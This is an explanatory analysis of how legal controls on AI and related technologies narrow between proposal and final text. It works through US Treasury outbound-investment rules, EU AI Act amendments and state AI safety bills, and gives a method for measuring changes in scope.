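# How AI and Technology Controls Narrow Between Announcement and Final Rule

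## What stages does a control pass through, and how can one tell that it has shrunk?

Governments restrict technologies they consider dangerous by banning sales, requiring licences, demanding notice of investments, or putting safety duties on developers. Any legal rule of this kind is a control. Its scope is the people, items and activities it covers, the duties it imposes, and which officials enforce it and when. The scope often shrinks between the day a government announces a control and the day the final text takes effect. A change between two versions that reduces scope is a narrowing. The term is neutral, since a narrowing can gut a control or repair it.

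Four groups of measures on AI and related technologies show this narrowing, along with some cases that run the other way. They are US screening of outbound investment (government review of Americans' investments in sensitive technology abroad), US export controls, the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models (models trained broadly to serve many tasks), and California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, together with the state laws that followed it. These measures took three routes into law. The text can change at many points on each route, publicly or privately, so anyone claiming that a control shrank has to know which stage each version comes from.

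### US agency rules

A US agency needs legal authority before it can regulate, usually from a statute but sometimes from a presidential order that delegates a power the president already holds. It may then publish an advance notice, which invites the public to help shape the proposal before it is drafted. The proposed rule comes next, normally with the full text of the planned regulation and the agency's reasons. Comments usually stay open for 30 to 60 days, and sometimes for 180 or more if the rule is complex. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) stresses that the agency must base the final rule on the record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on the number of comments for or against. If the comments lead it to make a major change, it may publish a supplemental proposal and start another round of comments. A change that is minor, or a "logical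 outgrowth" of the proposal, can go straight into the final rule, which makes it legally safer to cut provisions than to add them.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft of any significant rule twice, once before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), OIRA checks the cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the president's policy preferences. It also collects the views of other agencies, so a department that lost an argument earlier can press it again during the review. A rule can still change after publication. The agency can amend, suspend or repeal it, a court can vacate it, and Congress can void it by resolution or refuse to fund its enforcement. Suspension and defunding are easy to miss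 because they remove most of a rule's force without changing its text.

The US rule on outbound investment is a useful example because it went through nearly all of these stages. *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024) describes the process. In August 2023 the president signed an order naming three sectors (semiconductors, quantum technology and AI) and directing the Treasury to write the details. The Treasury issued an advance notice the same day and received 60 comment letters. It issued a proposed rule in June 2024, received over 40 more letters, and published the final rule that November, effective 2 January 2025.

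The effect of comments on a rule's text is hard to establish. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 2,664 substantive comments from 40 federal dockets on AI and found that business commenters supplied less evidence, relative to the length of their comments, than universities, governments and civil society groups did. Some of the earlier studies they review find that well-resourced businesses have an outsized influence on final rules. But Love, who analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. A reply to a comment in a rule's preamble is therefore poor evidence that the rule's scope changed, and one has to check the regulation itself.

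Some controls skip the proposal stage and are issued as interim final rules, which bind at or soon after publication, with comments taken afterwards. Agencies normally need "good cause" for this, such as an emergency. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the 116 major interim final rules issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. It reports that agencies cited good cause for 71 percent of them and asked for comments on 99 percent. Export controls do not need good cause, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts work under the export control statute, with limited exceptions, from the usual notice-and-comment procedure and from the usual provisions on court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, can therefore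 put a rule into force before taking comments. When a control is issued this way, any narrowing the public can see comes after the rule is in force.

### EU regulations

With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament then each examine the proposal and may amend it. The law passes only if both agree on the same text. The Council often agrees on an early common position, called a general approach. At any stage the two may send negotiators to closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues, and each institution must then formally approve any deal they reach, as the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out.

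Most of the bargaining happens in the trilogues, the stage the public sees least. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 term, when 86 percent of proposals passed at first reading. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. Members can still table amendments to a provisional deal in the full chamber, but any that pass send the text back to negotiation with the Council, so members face strong pressure to accept the deal unchanged. The negotiators work from a "four-column document", with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Once it becomes public, this document is nearly ideal for measuring changes in scope, because it puts three starting points beside the result.

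Much remains unsettled after a law is adopted. The AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, but developers also need technical standards, codes and guidelines to know what it requires. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on "high-risk" systems, the category with the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. For general-purpose AI models, the Act's name for foundation models, the Commission had not yet requested any standards and pointed developers to a code of practice. Following the code, unlike following a standard, does not give developers a legal presumption that they comply with the law.

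An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of the missing standards. Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules now apply from December 2027 for one group of systems and from August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

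### State bills

In California, a bill starts with one legislator. It goes to a policy committee, to a fiscal committee if it costs money, and to the floor, then through the same steps in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it, and a two-thirds vote in both houses overrides a veto, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. Legislators can amend the text repeatedly in committee and on the floor. The version history of SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists ten amendments between 20 March and 22 August 2024, five in each house. The governor vetoed the bill that September. All ten amended versions are public, so this is the easiest of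 the three routes to audit.

New York has an extra stage, which is much less open. The legislature passes most bills by June, and the governor may have until December to act. Before then, the governor's staff, the legislative leaders and the sponsor negotiate changes known as chapter amendments. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (New York Focus, 2024) describes a closed-door process in which a few officials change bills passed by a legislature of 213 members. The governor signs the original bill with a memo listing the agreed changes, and the sponsors promise to pass a second bill that makes them. As far as the good-government group Reinvent Albany could establish in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), that promise is only a handshake agreement.

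Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful AI models, on 19 December 2025, after she and the legislature had agreed to change it. Her memo, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), ends, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." The unamended version was still the law when the bill containing the changes followed on 6 January 2026.

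### Choosing a baseline and comparing versions

Whether a control has shrunk can depend on which earlier text it is compared with. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models; the Council and Parliament added it. The adopted rules for these models are therefore entirely an expansion of the 2021 proposal, but they could be narrower than Parliament's 2023 draft, which already had its own duties for such models. The president's order on outbound investment named whole sectors, so almost any workable rule would look narrow beside it. The Treasury's proposal offered alternative computing-power thresholds for a prohibition, so choosing the highest would count as a narrowing if the baseline is the lowest threshold, and as no change if it is the highest.

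A workable baseline is the earliest version with operative clauses, cited with its date and author. For a US rule, this is the proposed rule, or the interim final rule if there was no proposal. For an EU act, it is the first institutional position that contains the clause in question. For a state bill, it is the introduced text, but because a single legislator can introduce nearly anything, the version that the first house passed serves as a check. If a different reasonable baseline would reverse the result, the analyst should report both results.

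The comparison itself then goes line by line, and each change goes under one or more of five headings.

- *Who is covered*: the firms and people, including exemptions by size, nationality or type of institution.
- *What is covered*: the items, activities and technical cut-offs.
- *What they must do*: the duty, which can run from an outright ban through a licence to a notice or a record kept in a drawer.
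- *When it applies*: start dates, phase-ins, and exceptions for things that already exist.
- *Who enforces it*: the responsible body and the penalties it can seek.

AI controls often use a number to define what they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, and a compute threshold is the level above which a rule covers the model. Lawmakers like these thresholds because developers can calculate training compute themselves, before anyone knows what the model can do. The last version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) if the computing cost more than $100 million.

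A record of how a control narrowed should also include any widening. The EU's 2026 amendment narrowed "when" by delaying the high-risk rules, but it widened "what" by banning "nudifier" apps, which fabricate nude images of real people. A headline calling the Act weaker and one calling it stronger would each have had some basis. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, judges in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment changed little of substance and only gave Brussels more time.

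A hypothetical rule shows why nobody should combine the five headings into one percentage. Suppose an agency proposes that firms must obtain a licence before training any model that uses more than 10^25 operations. The draft covers 40 firms, which train 200 such models a year. After the comments, the agency exempts firms with yearly revenue under $100 million. Only 12 firms remain, but they train 160 of the 200 models. The final text also replaces the licence with a notice due within 30 days after training ends, and it takes effect a year later than proposed.

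| Heading | Draft | Final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 40 firms | 12 firms | 70% fewer firms |
| What | 200 models a year | 160 models a year | 20% fewer models |
| Duty | Licence before training | Notice after training | Models the agency can block: from 200 to none |
| When | On publication | One year later | A year with no coverage |
| Enforcer | The agency | The agency | None |

A critic can truthfully report a cut of 70 percent, counting firms, or 100 percent, counting powers of refusal, and the agency can truthfully report 20 percent, counting models. The average of the three, about 63 percent, is meaningless because firms, models and powers of refusal have no common unit. A count of firms alone can also mislead. If the agency had kept all 40 firms and only replaced the licence with a notice, the count would show no narrowing, although the agency would have lost its only means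 of stopping anything. If it had kept the licence for only the 12 large firms, the count would show a 70 percent cut, yet the agency could still have refused four models in every five. Anyone worried about dangerous models would probably prefer the second outcome, despite its larger cut in the number of firms.

### Three traps

Bargaining makes it harder to tell how much a control has shrunk. People who expect to make concessions ask for more than they hope to get, which makes the later narrowing look larger than it is. An opening text can also be weaker than the final one. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), from the New York politics magazine City & State, reports that Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a near copy of California's SB 53, a lighter 2025 law on the same subject, and treated it as a best offer. Legislators then won back,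 among other things, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, where SB 53 allows 15 days. The final deal is broader than Hochul's opening text but much narrower than the bill the legislature passed in June, since it dropped a ban on releasing unsafe models. It is seldom possible to prove that a clause was only ever a bargaining chip, but clues include an author who never defends it or a duty with no mechanism for carrying it out.

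Narrowing can also happen before a proposal is published, when there is no earlier text to compare it with. Researchers have counted the outside contacts behind the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air emissions, a field far from AI. According to a review of that research in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the agency and outside parties had an average of 178 contacts per rule before the proposal appeared, more than twice the average number of comments afterwards. Industry dominated those contacts. Between proposal and final rule, 83 percent of the changes weakened the rule. Comparing the published texts can catch those changes, but not the loss of a clause that industry had persuaded the agency to leave out of the proposal.

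Executive Order 12866, which governs White House review of rules, requires agencies to identify the substantive changes between the draft they sent to OIRA and the text they published, and to say which ones OIRA suggested. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Changes recommended by OIRA (June 2012)* (2012) is one such disclosure. However, agencies have not always kept these records well, and the requirement covers only changes made after the formal submission. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, an older study of OIRA's role, notes that the office also reviews some drafts informally before then.

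The scope of a control based on a compute threshold can change while its text stays the same. Suppose the training compute of a typical new model triples each year. A developer whose models start at 10^25 operations, below a 10^26 threshold, reaches 9 × 10^25 after two years and 2.7 × 10^26 after three, at which point the control covers that developer. How many models will cross a threshold, and when, has to be forecast, but the number should rise as long as developers keep scaling up. If the agency later raises the threshold to 10^27, a comparison of the texts will show a narrowing, even though the new threshold may only restore the coverage the drafters originally intended. The remedy is to apply both versions to the models of the same date.

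SB 1047 would have covered training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The two conditions coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing had become cheaper than that, the effective compute threshold would have risen. At fifty cents, for example, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $50 million, and only runs above 2 × 10^26 would have been covered. The bill also let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, and kept the old figure in force if the agency did nothing.

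### Harmful and corrective narrowing

Once a narrowing is on record, an analyst can largely tell whether it matters by asking two questions. The first is whether the danger that the control's stated purpose is to prevent could arise about as easily through what was dropped as through what remains. The second is whether someone the control still covers could rearrange their affairs to fit through the gap. If either answer is yes, the change has removed some of the target, and the narrowing is harmful by the control's own standard. If both are no, the change has removed only unintended coverage, and the narrowing is corrective. The analyst has to take the purpose from the control's own documents, such as an executive order, a bill's findings or a rule's preamble, or the test will only reflect the analyst's opinion of the policy.

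In the invented rule, the 28 exempt firms still train 40 powerful models a year. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, the revenue exemption fails on both counts, because low revenue doesn't make a model safer and a large firm might train its next one through a small affiliate. An exemption for models that only forecast the weather would probably pass.

A carve-out removes something a control would otherwise cover, but it does not always weaken the control. The Treasury wanted to stop investments that give Chinese technology firms both capital and less tangible help, such as managerial advice and access to networks. Its proposed rule excepted publicly traded shares, which seldom bring such intangible help. The rule withheld the exception from investors who obtained rights beyond standard minority protections, so the exception did not cover the investments more likely to bring that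 help.

The RAISE Act is harder to judge. Its heavier duties originally depended on training compute and training cost, but in the final version they depend on compute and a yearly revenue threshold of $500 million. City & State points out that some AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), by a firm that tracks state legislation, concludes that both versions reach the most advanced developers. Both observations can be true, but the law is meant to prevent catastrophes caused by models, and a model is no less capable because its developer earns little. This narrowing therefore affects the law's target, although developers above the compute threshold must still provide lighter transparency reports whatever they earn. The final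 text also leaves out "distilled" models, smaller ones that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. Whether that omission is harmful depends on how much of the larger model's dangerous ability the smaller one keeps, which experiments would have to measure. The exemption for accredited universities doing academic research was in earlier versions too, so it is not a narrowing.

### The case for narrow controls

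Some people make a serious argument for keeping controls narrow from the start. A broad rule catches much harmless activity, so firms pay legal fees for harmless cases and officials spend time on them that could have gone to dangerous ones. Unclear limits also make cautious firms avoid lawful business. If other countries do not adopt similar controls, the work may move to competitors abroad, and the government that imposed the control then loses influence without reducing the danger. Many of those who wrote to the Treasury about outbound investment made similar arguments. They asked for clear definitions and a targeted programme with fewer unintended consequences for American competitiveness, and some wanted a rule no more burdensome than its aims required.

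The Treasury accepted much of this argument but said it also had to avoid loopholes that would undermine the order. A narrow control depends on its drafters guessing correctly which version of a technology or transaction will matter, and it gives people just inside its limits a reason to move outside them. It does not always reduce the work for officials, since someone has to police the boundary. A rule called "targeted" may cover what it was meant to cover, or very little. The argument for narrow controls may still be right, but many of the letters on the Treasury's advance notice came from business associations, so officials probably heard more about the burdens of coverage than about the risks of gaps.

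The argument for narrow controls is strongest when drafters can name a target that is hard to change, such as a particular kind of chip-making machine that few companies can build. It is much weaker when the control depends on something the regulated firm can adjust, such as the size of a training run or which affiliate carries it out.

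## How did US screening of investment in Chinese AI change from bill to rule?

The US programme for screening outbound investment depends on how much computing a Chinese developer uses to train a model and which company in a group takes the money, both of which the people it regulates can rearrange. The U.S. Department of the Treasury published a marked-up comparison of its first proposal and the 2024 final rule, which makes this one of the easier controls to audit. Since then, Congress has passed an act on the programme and the Treasury has proposed a second rule. In the AI provisions, the Treasury kept most of the technical clauses, made concessions mainly on the financial ones, and now proposes to ban far more than it did in 2024.

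The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* traces proposals in Congress to screen such investment back to 2016, when members were concerned about the transfer of American technology and know-how in sensitive sectors. Congress did not enact a screening law until December 2025, so the president acted first, using emergency powers. The failed bills are a poor baseline for judging the Treasury's rule, because the Treasury was carrying out the president's order and had no duty to match them.

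### From the order to a draft rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings in foreign-owned property. Under the order, Americans would have to notify the Treasury of investments in technologies that might contribute to the threat to national security, and the Treasury would prohibit investments in those that posed a "particularly acute" threat. China, with Hong Kong and Macau, was the only country of concern. The order left the Treasury to decide which semiconductors, quantum devices and AI systems fell into each category, so investors could not yet tell whether a particular AI deal would be legal.

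After that, the planned rules first became broader. The advance notice of August 2023 would have required investors to report investments in AI systems designed exclusively for certain non-military uses. The June 2024 proposal dropped the word "exclusively" and added a second trigger based on training compute. Some commenters also complained that the proposal covered more kinds of deals than the advance notice had, including joint ventures and investments that steer an existing Chinese company into sensitive work. In the preamble to the final rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury defended the additions, saying that such deals bring a Chinese company American help as well as money.

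Under the proposal, and under the final rule too, a deal falls within the control only if four things are true:

- The investor is a US person, meaning a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone who is in the United States.
- The deal is of a listed kind, such as buying shares, setting up a joint venture, building a plant in China, or putting money into a foreign fund.
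- The company at the other end is Chinese, or at least half-owned by Chinese persons, and does one of the listed kinds of work. A company elsewhere can also qualify if it has a stake in such firms and depends on them for most of its finances.
- The investor knew all this, or would have known it after a "reasonable and diligent inquiry".

Whether a transaction is notifiable or prohibited depends on the technology involved. An investor has up to 30 days after completing a notifiable transaction to file, so the Treasury may learn of the deal too late to do more than record it. For a prohibited transaction, the Treasury can seek penalties and make the investor sell.

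### The AI clauses, line by line

The June 2024 proposal contained numbered alternatives for every compute threshold, and the Treasury chose among them in October. The account below is based on the marked-up comparison and the preamble.

| AI clause | Proposed rule, June 2024 | Final rule, October 2024 | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, by training compute | Above 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations | Above 10^23 | Widest option |
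| Notice, by purpose | Designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Same | None |
| Prohibition, by training compute | Above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Middle option |
| Prohibition, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Above 10^23 or 10^24 | Above 10^24 | Narrower option |
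| Prohibition, by purpose | Designed exclusively, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Same | None |
| Changing another firm's technology | Any modification counts as developing it | Only a "substantive" modification counts | Narrower |
| Fine-tuning another firm's model for internal use | No exception | Exempt, apart from listed uses | Narrower |

The proposal left open how strictly the US would treat investment in a given company. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a general chatbot with 3 × 10^24 operations and has no military or surveillance customers. Under the strictest set of options, Americans could not have invested in it. Under the middle set, they could have invested but would have had to notify the Treasury. Under the loosest set, which required notice at 10^25 operations and prohibited investment at 10^26, they could have invested without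 notifying the Treasury. The final rule requires notice, so for this company it is more lenient than the strictest set but not the other two.

The Treasury also did not follow the comments on the main thresholds. Several commenters asked for prohibition to start at 10^26, which they thought would catch the truly dangerous systems and match the figure in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Treasury chose 10^25 after looking at how many large models existed at each level and where they came from. It set the notice threshold in much the same way, by counting the publicly known Chinese models that each of three options would cover. No commenter had stated a preference among the three. Such thresholds become outdated quickly, mainly because the technology changes, and the rule directs the Treasury to review them periodically.

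The clause on biological models did narrow, to a threshold that one commenter had asked for. These models learn from data such as DNA sequences, and their threshold is lower because of a worry that even a fairly small one could be dangerous. The stricter option would have barred American investors from backing a Chinese biological model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations. Such a model still exceeds the general notice trigger of 10^23, so under the final rule the investor has to report the deal to the Treasury, but the Treasury cannot stop it.

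One commenter instead sought a stricter reading of the rule. A developer could stay below a threshold by training several small models and then combining them, so the commenter asked the Treasury to confirm that it would count their compute together. The Treasury agreed, and added that if a model is built by transferring knowledge from another model, the compute used for both counts toward its total. For example, if a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on a smaller one that imitates it, the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. That exceeds the prohibition threshold, although neither training run does so alone. The Treasury made this point only in the preamble. The regulation refers to the "quantity of computing power" used in training, and a court might read those words differently.

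### The carve-outs, with an example of each

Most of the narrowing between June and October 2024 came through exceptions that the Treasury added or enlarged.

Commenters pointed out that many firms now build other companies' AI into their own systems, and that the proposal might treat all of them as AI developers. The final rule exempts a company that customises someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on the company's own data), strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. A Chinese hospital chain could adapt a very large model to draft its own letters to patients, for instance, and Americans could still invest in the chain without having to notify the government. The exemption ends if the chain sells or licenses the adapted model, or uses it for the military, government intelligence, mass surveillance, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking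 a system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots. This looks like a corrective narrowing, since the rule still covers the dangerous uses and firms that want to make money from their adapted models.

The exception for small holdings concerns companies outside China. Such a company can be covered if it has a stake, a board seat or contractual power in Chinese firms that do listed work, and if more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to them. The proposal counted every such firm. The final rule counts only those that account for at least $50,000 a year of the measure in question, and it ignores ordinary holdings of listed shares. For example, a Singapore holding company might have revenue of $1 million, with $460,000 from one Chinese chip designer and $30,000 from each of three others. The four together supply 55 percent, so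 the proposal would have covered the company. The final rule leaves out the three small ones, and the remaining 46 percent is less than half. Because the $50,000 minimum is so low, a large group could hide little of importance beneath it. Commenters had wanted to ignore any stake below 10 or 25 percent, but the Treasury refused, partly because investors could manipulate a percentage of ownership more easily than an amount of money.

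Whether the control on fund investments narrowed between the proposal and the final rule depends on which of the Treasury's two proposed exceptions is the baseline, and either is a fair choice. The control covers limited partners in foreign funds, meaning investors who put money into a fund and leave the decisions to its managers. American funds have to obey the rule themselves. One proposed exception would have excused a passive partner whose commitment was no more than half of the fund's assets, or who had a contractual promise that the fund would not use the money for a prohibited deal. The other would have excused only commitments of up to $1 million. The final rule excuses commitments of up to $2 million, and larger ones if the fund makes a binding promise to keep that investor's money out of deals that the rule covers. An investor who puts $1.5 million into a foreign fund is therefore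 exempt under the final rule but would not have been under the $1 million alternative. A university that puts $40 million into a $200 million foreign fund would have been exempt under the first alternative because its share is only 20 percent, and it now needs the promise.

The final rule gave lenders clearer relief. The proposal covered loans that the lender could convert into shares and loans that let the lender make management decisions or appoint directors. Several lenders raised objections about loans that go bad, when a bank may need to replace managers or seize shares pledged as security. The final rule still covers convertible loans, but it covers other loans only if they give the lender a share of profits, the power to appoint directors, or similar rights that usually belong to owners rather than lenders. Suppose an American bank lends to a Chinese carmaker and takes shares in one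 of its subsidiaries as security. The subsidiary later starts designing advanced chips, and the carmaker defaults. The bank can take the shares under the final rule, though it might not have been able to under the proposal, because it did not know when it made the loan that the subsidiary did such work.

The proposed rule already included an exception for publicly traded securities. It lets an American pension fund without special rights buy shares in a Chinese AI company on the Hong Kong exchange, regardless of what models the company trains or how much the fund invests. The final rule widened the exception slightly to cover shares and options that employees receive as pay, as well as derivatives (contracts whose value follows that of another asset) that carry no right to acquire shares or other assets of the Chinese company. Whether the exception is a serious gap depends on the purpose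 of the control. A pension fund holding 0.1 percent of a listed company provides none of the advice and contacts that worried the Treasury. But one commenter on the proposal endorsed efforts to keep companies that pose a threat out of American capital markets altogether, and anyone with that aim would see the exception as a very large gap.

The change that weakened the control most was probably a later cut-off date for exempting existing commitments. Investors in funds and start-ups often promise a sum in advance and pay it over several years. The proposal exempted payments under binding promises made before 9 August 2023, the day of the order. The final rule moved the cut-off to 2 January 2025, the day it took effect. Because the rule had been public since 28 October 2024, investors had 66 days to read what would soon be illegal and sign commitments they could keep paying afterwards. A general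 ban on evasion might reach the most blatant cases. The Treasury had a decent reason to move the original date, since nobody in 2023 could have known which deals a later rule would prohibit, but that only justifies a cut-off on the day the final text appeared. The extra two months were harmful because they let investors rearrange their affairs to avoid the ban, although this gap closes as the old commitments run out.

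### What the Treasury refused

The Treasury refused more requests than it granted, and most of its refusals preserved the technical side of the rule. Commenters asked for a narrower definition of an AI system, an exclusion for medical AI, and exemptions for robots used in patient care and in cars. Others worried about investment in healthcare, education and agriculture. The Treasury kept the definition and the robotics clause and rejected exemptions by sector, reasoning that the same system can often serve civilian and military purposes. It also refused chip companies' request to drop the notice requirement for older "legacy" designs and a separate request to abolish the notice tier.

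Investors also wanted to reduce the burden of checking a Chinese company's business. They asked for a safe harbour, meaning a list of steps that would protect them from punishment if they followed it. The Treasury instead promised to judge the thoroughness of an inquiry on all the circumstances, and limited most of the checking to the parties to the deal. It also refused to publish a list of Chinese companies that fall within the control. It argued that a list would go out of date and miss young companies that officials had not heard of, that companies could restructure to get off it, and that investors might treat every unlisted name as safe. The Treasury also refused to ignore small amounts of sensitive work. In its view, any amount raises a security concern because American help could matter most to early-stage firms.

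The Treasury also refused some requests from the financial industry. A bank that buys shares in a Chinese AI company before its stock-market listing, in order to resell them, is still making a covered investment. An investor who bought a convertible interest after the rule took effect cannot convert it if the company has since moved into prohibited work. The Treasury also declined to set up a licensing system. Instead, it offered case-by-case exemptions for deals in the national interest, which it expects to grant only in exceptional circumstances.

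A few commenters wanted a stronger rule. One suggested requiring notice of any AI system that "may be used" for military or surveillance purposes, which would have spared investors from working out what the designers intended. Another wanted the prohibition to cover the large computing clusters that developers need to train the most advanced models. The Treasury rejected the first idea and postponed the second, saying it needed more analysis to avoid affecting clusters built for commercial work. So a refusal in the preamble does not always mean that the Treasury resisted industry, and a count of requests granted and refused would be weak evidence about influence.

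The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the second proposed rule, reports about 100 filings under the notice tier in roughly 21 months, or fewer than five a month for semiconductors and AI combined. The filers included venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individual investors. The low count could mean that Americans were making few such investments anyway, that the rule scared them off, or that some did not report. The Treasury evidently thinks the last explanation is possible, since it says it has been watching for deals that investors should have reported or should not have made. It gives no figure for the deals that never happened, which readers would need to judge the prohibition.

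### Congress puts the programme into law

On 18 December 2025 Congress enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) as part of the annual defence bill. An article on the legal commentary site JD Supra stresses that the Act gives the programme express statutory authority. That matters because one commenter argued in 2024 that emergency powers could not support the rule at all. The programme no longer depends on an emergency declaration that the president must renew every year.

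The Act also expands what the Treasury can cover. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a news report based on the department's announcement, lists five sectors: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and supercomputing, and hypersonic systems. The Treasury may add others after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments. Some of this was already covered, since the 2024 rule prohibited investment in makers of certain powerful supercomputers. The list of countries also grew. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in the Associated Press report *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, name Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the additions.

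Congress let the Treasury set the technical parameters that separate prohibited from notifiable technology in each sector. The Treasury therefore chose all the AI limits described below, and it could reverse them without going to Congress.

### The October 2026 proposal

The Treasury issued its proposed rule on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the rule would prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The proposal calls it a "Super Intelligence" system, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. A flat ban would make the notice tier, the compute thresholds and the list of military and surveillance purposes unnecessary. Investment in the invented chatbot developer, with its 3 × 10^24 operations, would be prohibited instead of requiring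 notice. The ban would also apply to investment in a start-up that trained a tiny model with 10^20 operations to sort parcels, which the 2024 rule did not cover.

Without the thresholds and purposes in the 2024 rule, the definition of an AI system alone decides how far the ban extends. The 2024 definition covered any software, hardware, application or tool that works even partly by means of AI. The Treasury could refuse requests to narrow it because the thresholds and purposes limited the ban. It now intends to carry over certain definitions from the current rule where the Act allows it. If the definition of an AI system survives unchanged, a company that designs a shopping app around its own recommendation software could be off limits to American investors. In 2024 the Treasury said it wanted to avoid covering developers of consumer products that have no bearing on national security, so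 either that aim has changed or the final text will need a new way to achieve it.

Biotechnology is the other large addition. The 2024 rule covered biology mainly through AI models trained on biological sequences. The Treasury now proposes to cover biotechnology as a separate sector, using its power to go beyond the five sectors that Congress listed.

Some parts of the proposal would narrow the controls. According to Wiseman and Tang, the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The 2024 rule had no general minimum and used a $50,000 figure only in calculations for companies outside China. Under the proposal as reported, an American could legally invest $40,000 in an AI start-up in Shenzhen but not $60,000.

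*Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, a Rhodium Group note published eight days after the proposal, calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls. It treats the proposal as evidence that competition with China sets hard limits on President Trump's willingness to make deals. That may be right, but a proposed rule is weak evidence of hard limits until the Treasury adopts it. An agency might also propose a flat ban if it expected to narrow it later. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told the Associated Press that the proposal was the first step in "a fairly long process".

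### What to compare when the final rule appears

Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, which leaves the Treasury 96 days. In 2024 it took 85 days from the close of comments to the final text. When the new rule comes out, readers can compare it with the October 2026 proposal to see what the comments and internal review changed, and with the 2024 final rule to see whether Americans face a wider control than before.

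| Provision | Final rule, 2024 | Proposed rule, October 2026 | What would count as narrowing from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Notice above 10^23 operations, prohibition above 10^25, or either by purpose | Prohibition for any AI system | Thresholds return, or civilian uses become exempt |
| Sectors | Semiconductors, quantum technology, AI | Adds supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology | Biotechnology drops out or shrinks |
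| Minimum investment | None in general | $50,000 | A higher figure |
| Listed shares | Excepted, without special rights | Stock purchases excluded | Looser conditions on investors' rights |

If the final rule restored the notice requirement above 10^23 operations and the prohibition above 10^25, the press would correctly report that the Treasury had abandoned its ban on AI investment, but the AI thresholds would be the same as in 2024. If it prohibited investment above 10^25 and dropped the notice requirement, the AI clauses would be narrower than in both earlier versions. The Treasury could retreat more easily in some sectors than in others. It added biotechnology on its own initiative, so it could remove that sector without having to explain itself to Congress as it would if it removed hypersonic systems.

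Given how the 2024 rule changed, three smaller clauses deserve as much attention as the ban. The first is the definition of an AI system, together with any successor to the exemption for internal fine-tuning. The second is whether the $50,000 minimum counts linked payments together, because an investor could otherwise split $120,000 into three payments of $40,000. The third is the cut-off for earlier commitments. If the Treasury again excuses any commitment made before the effective date, investors will again have time to sign deals before the rule applies.

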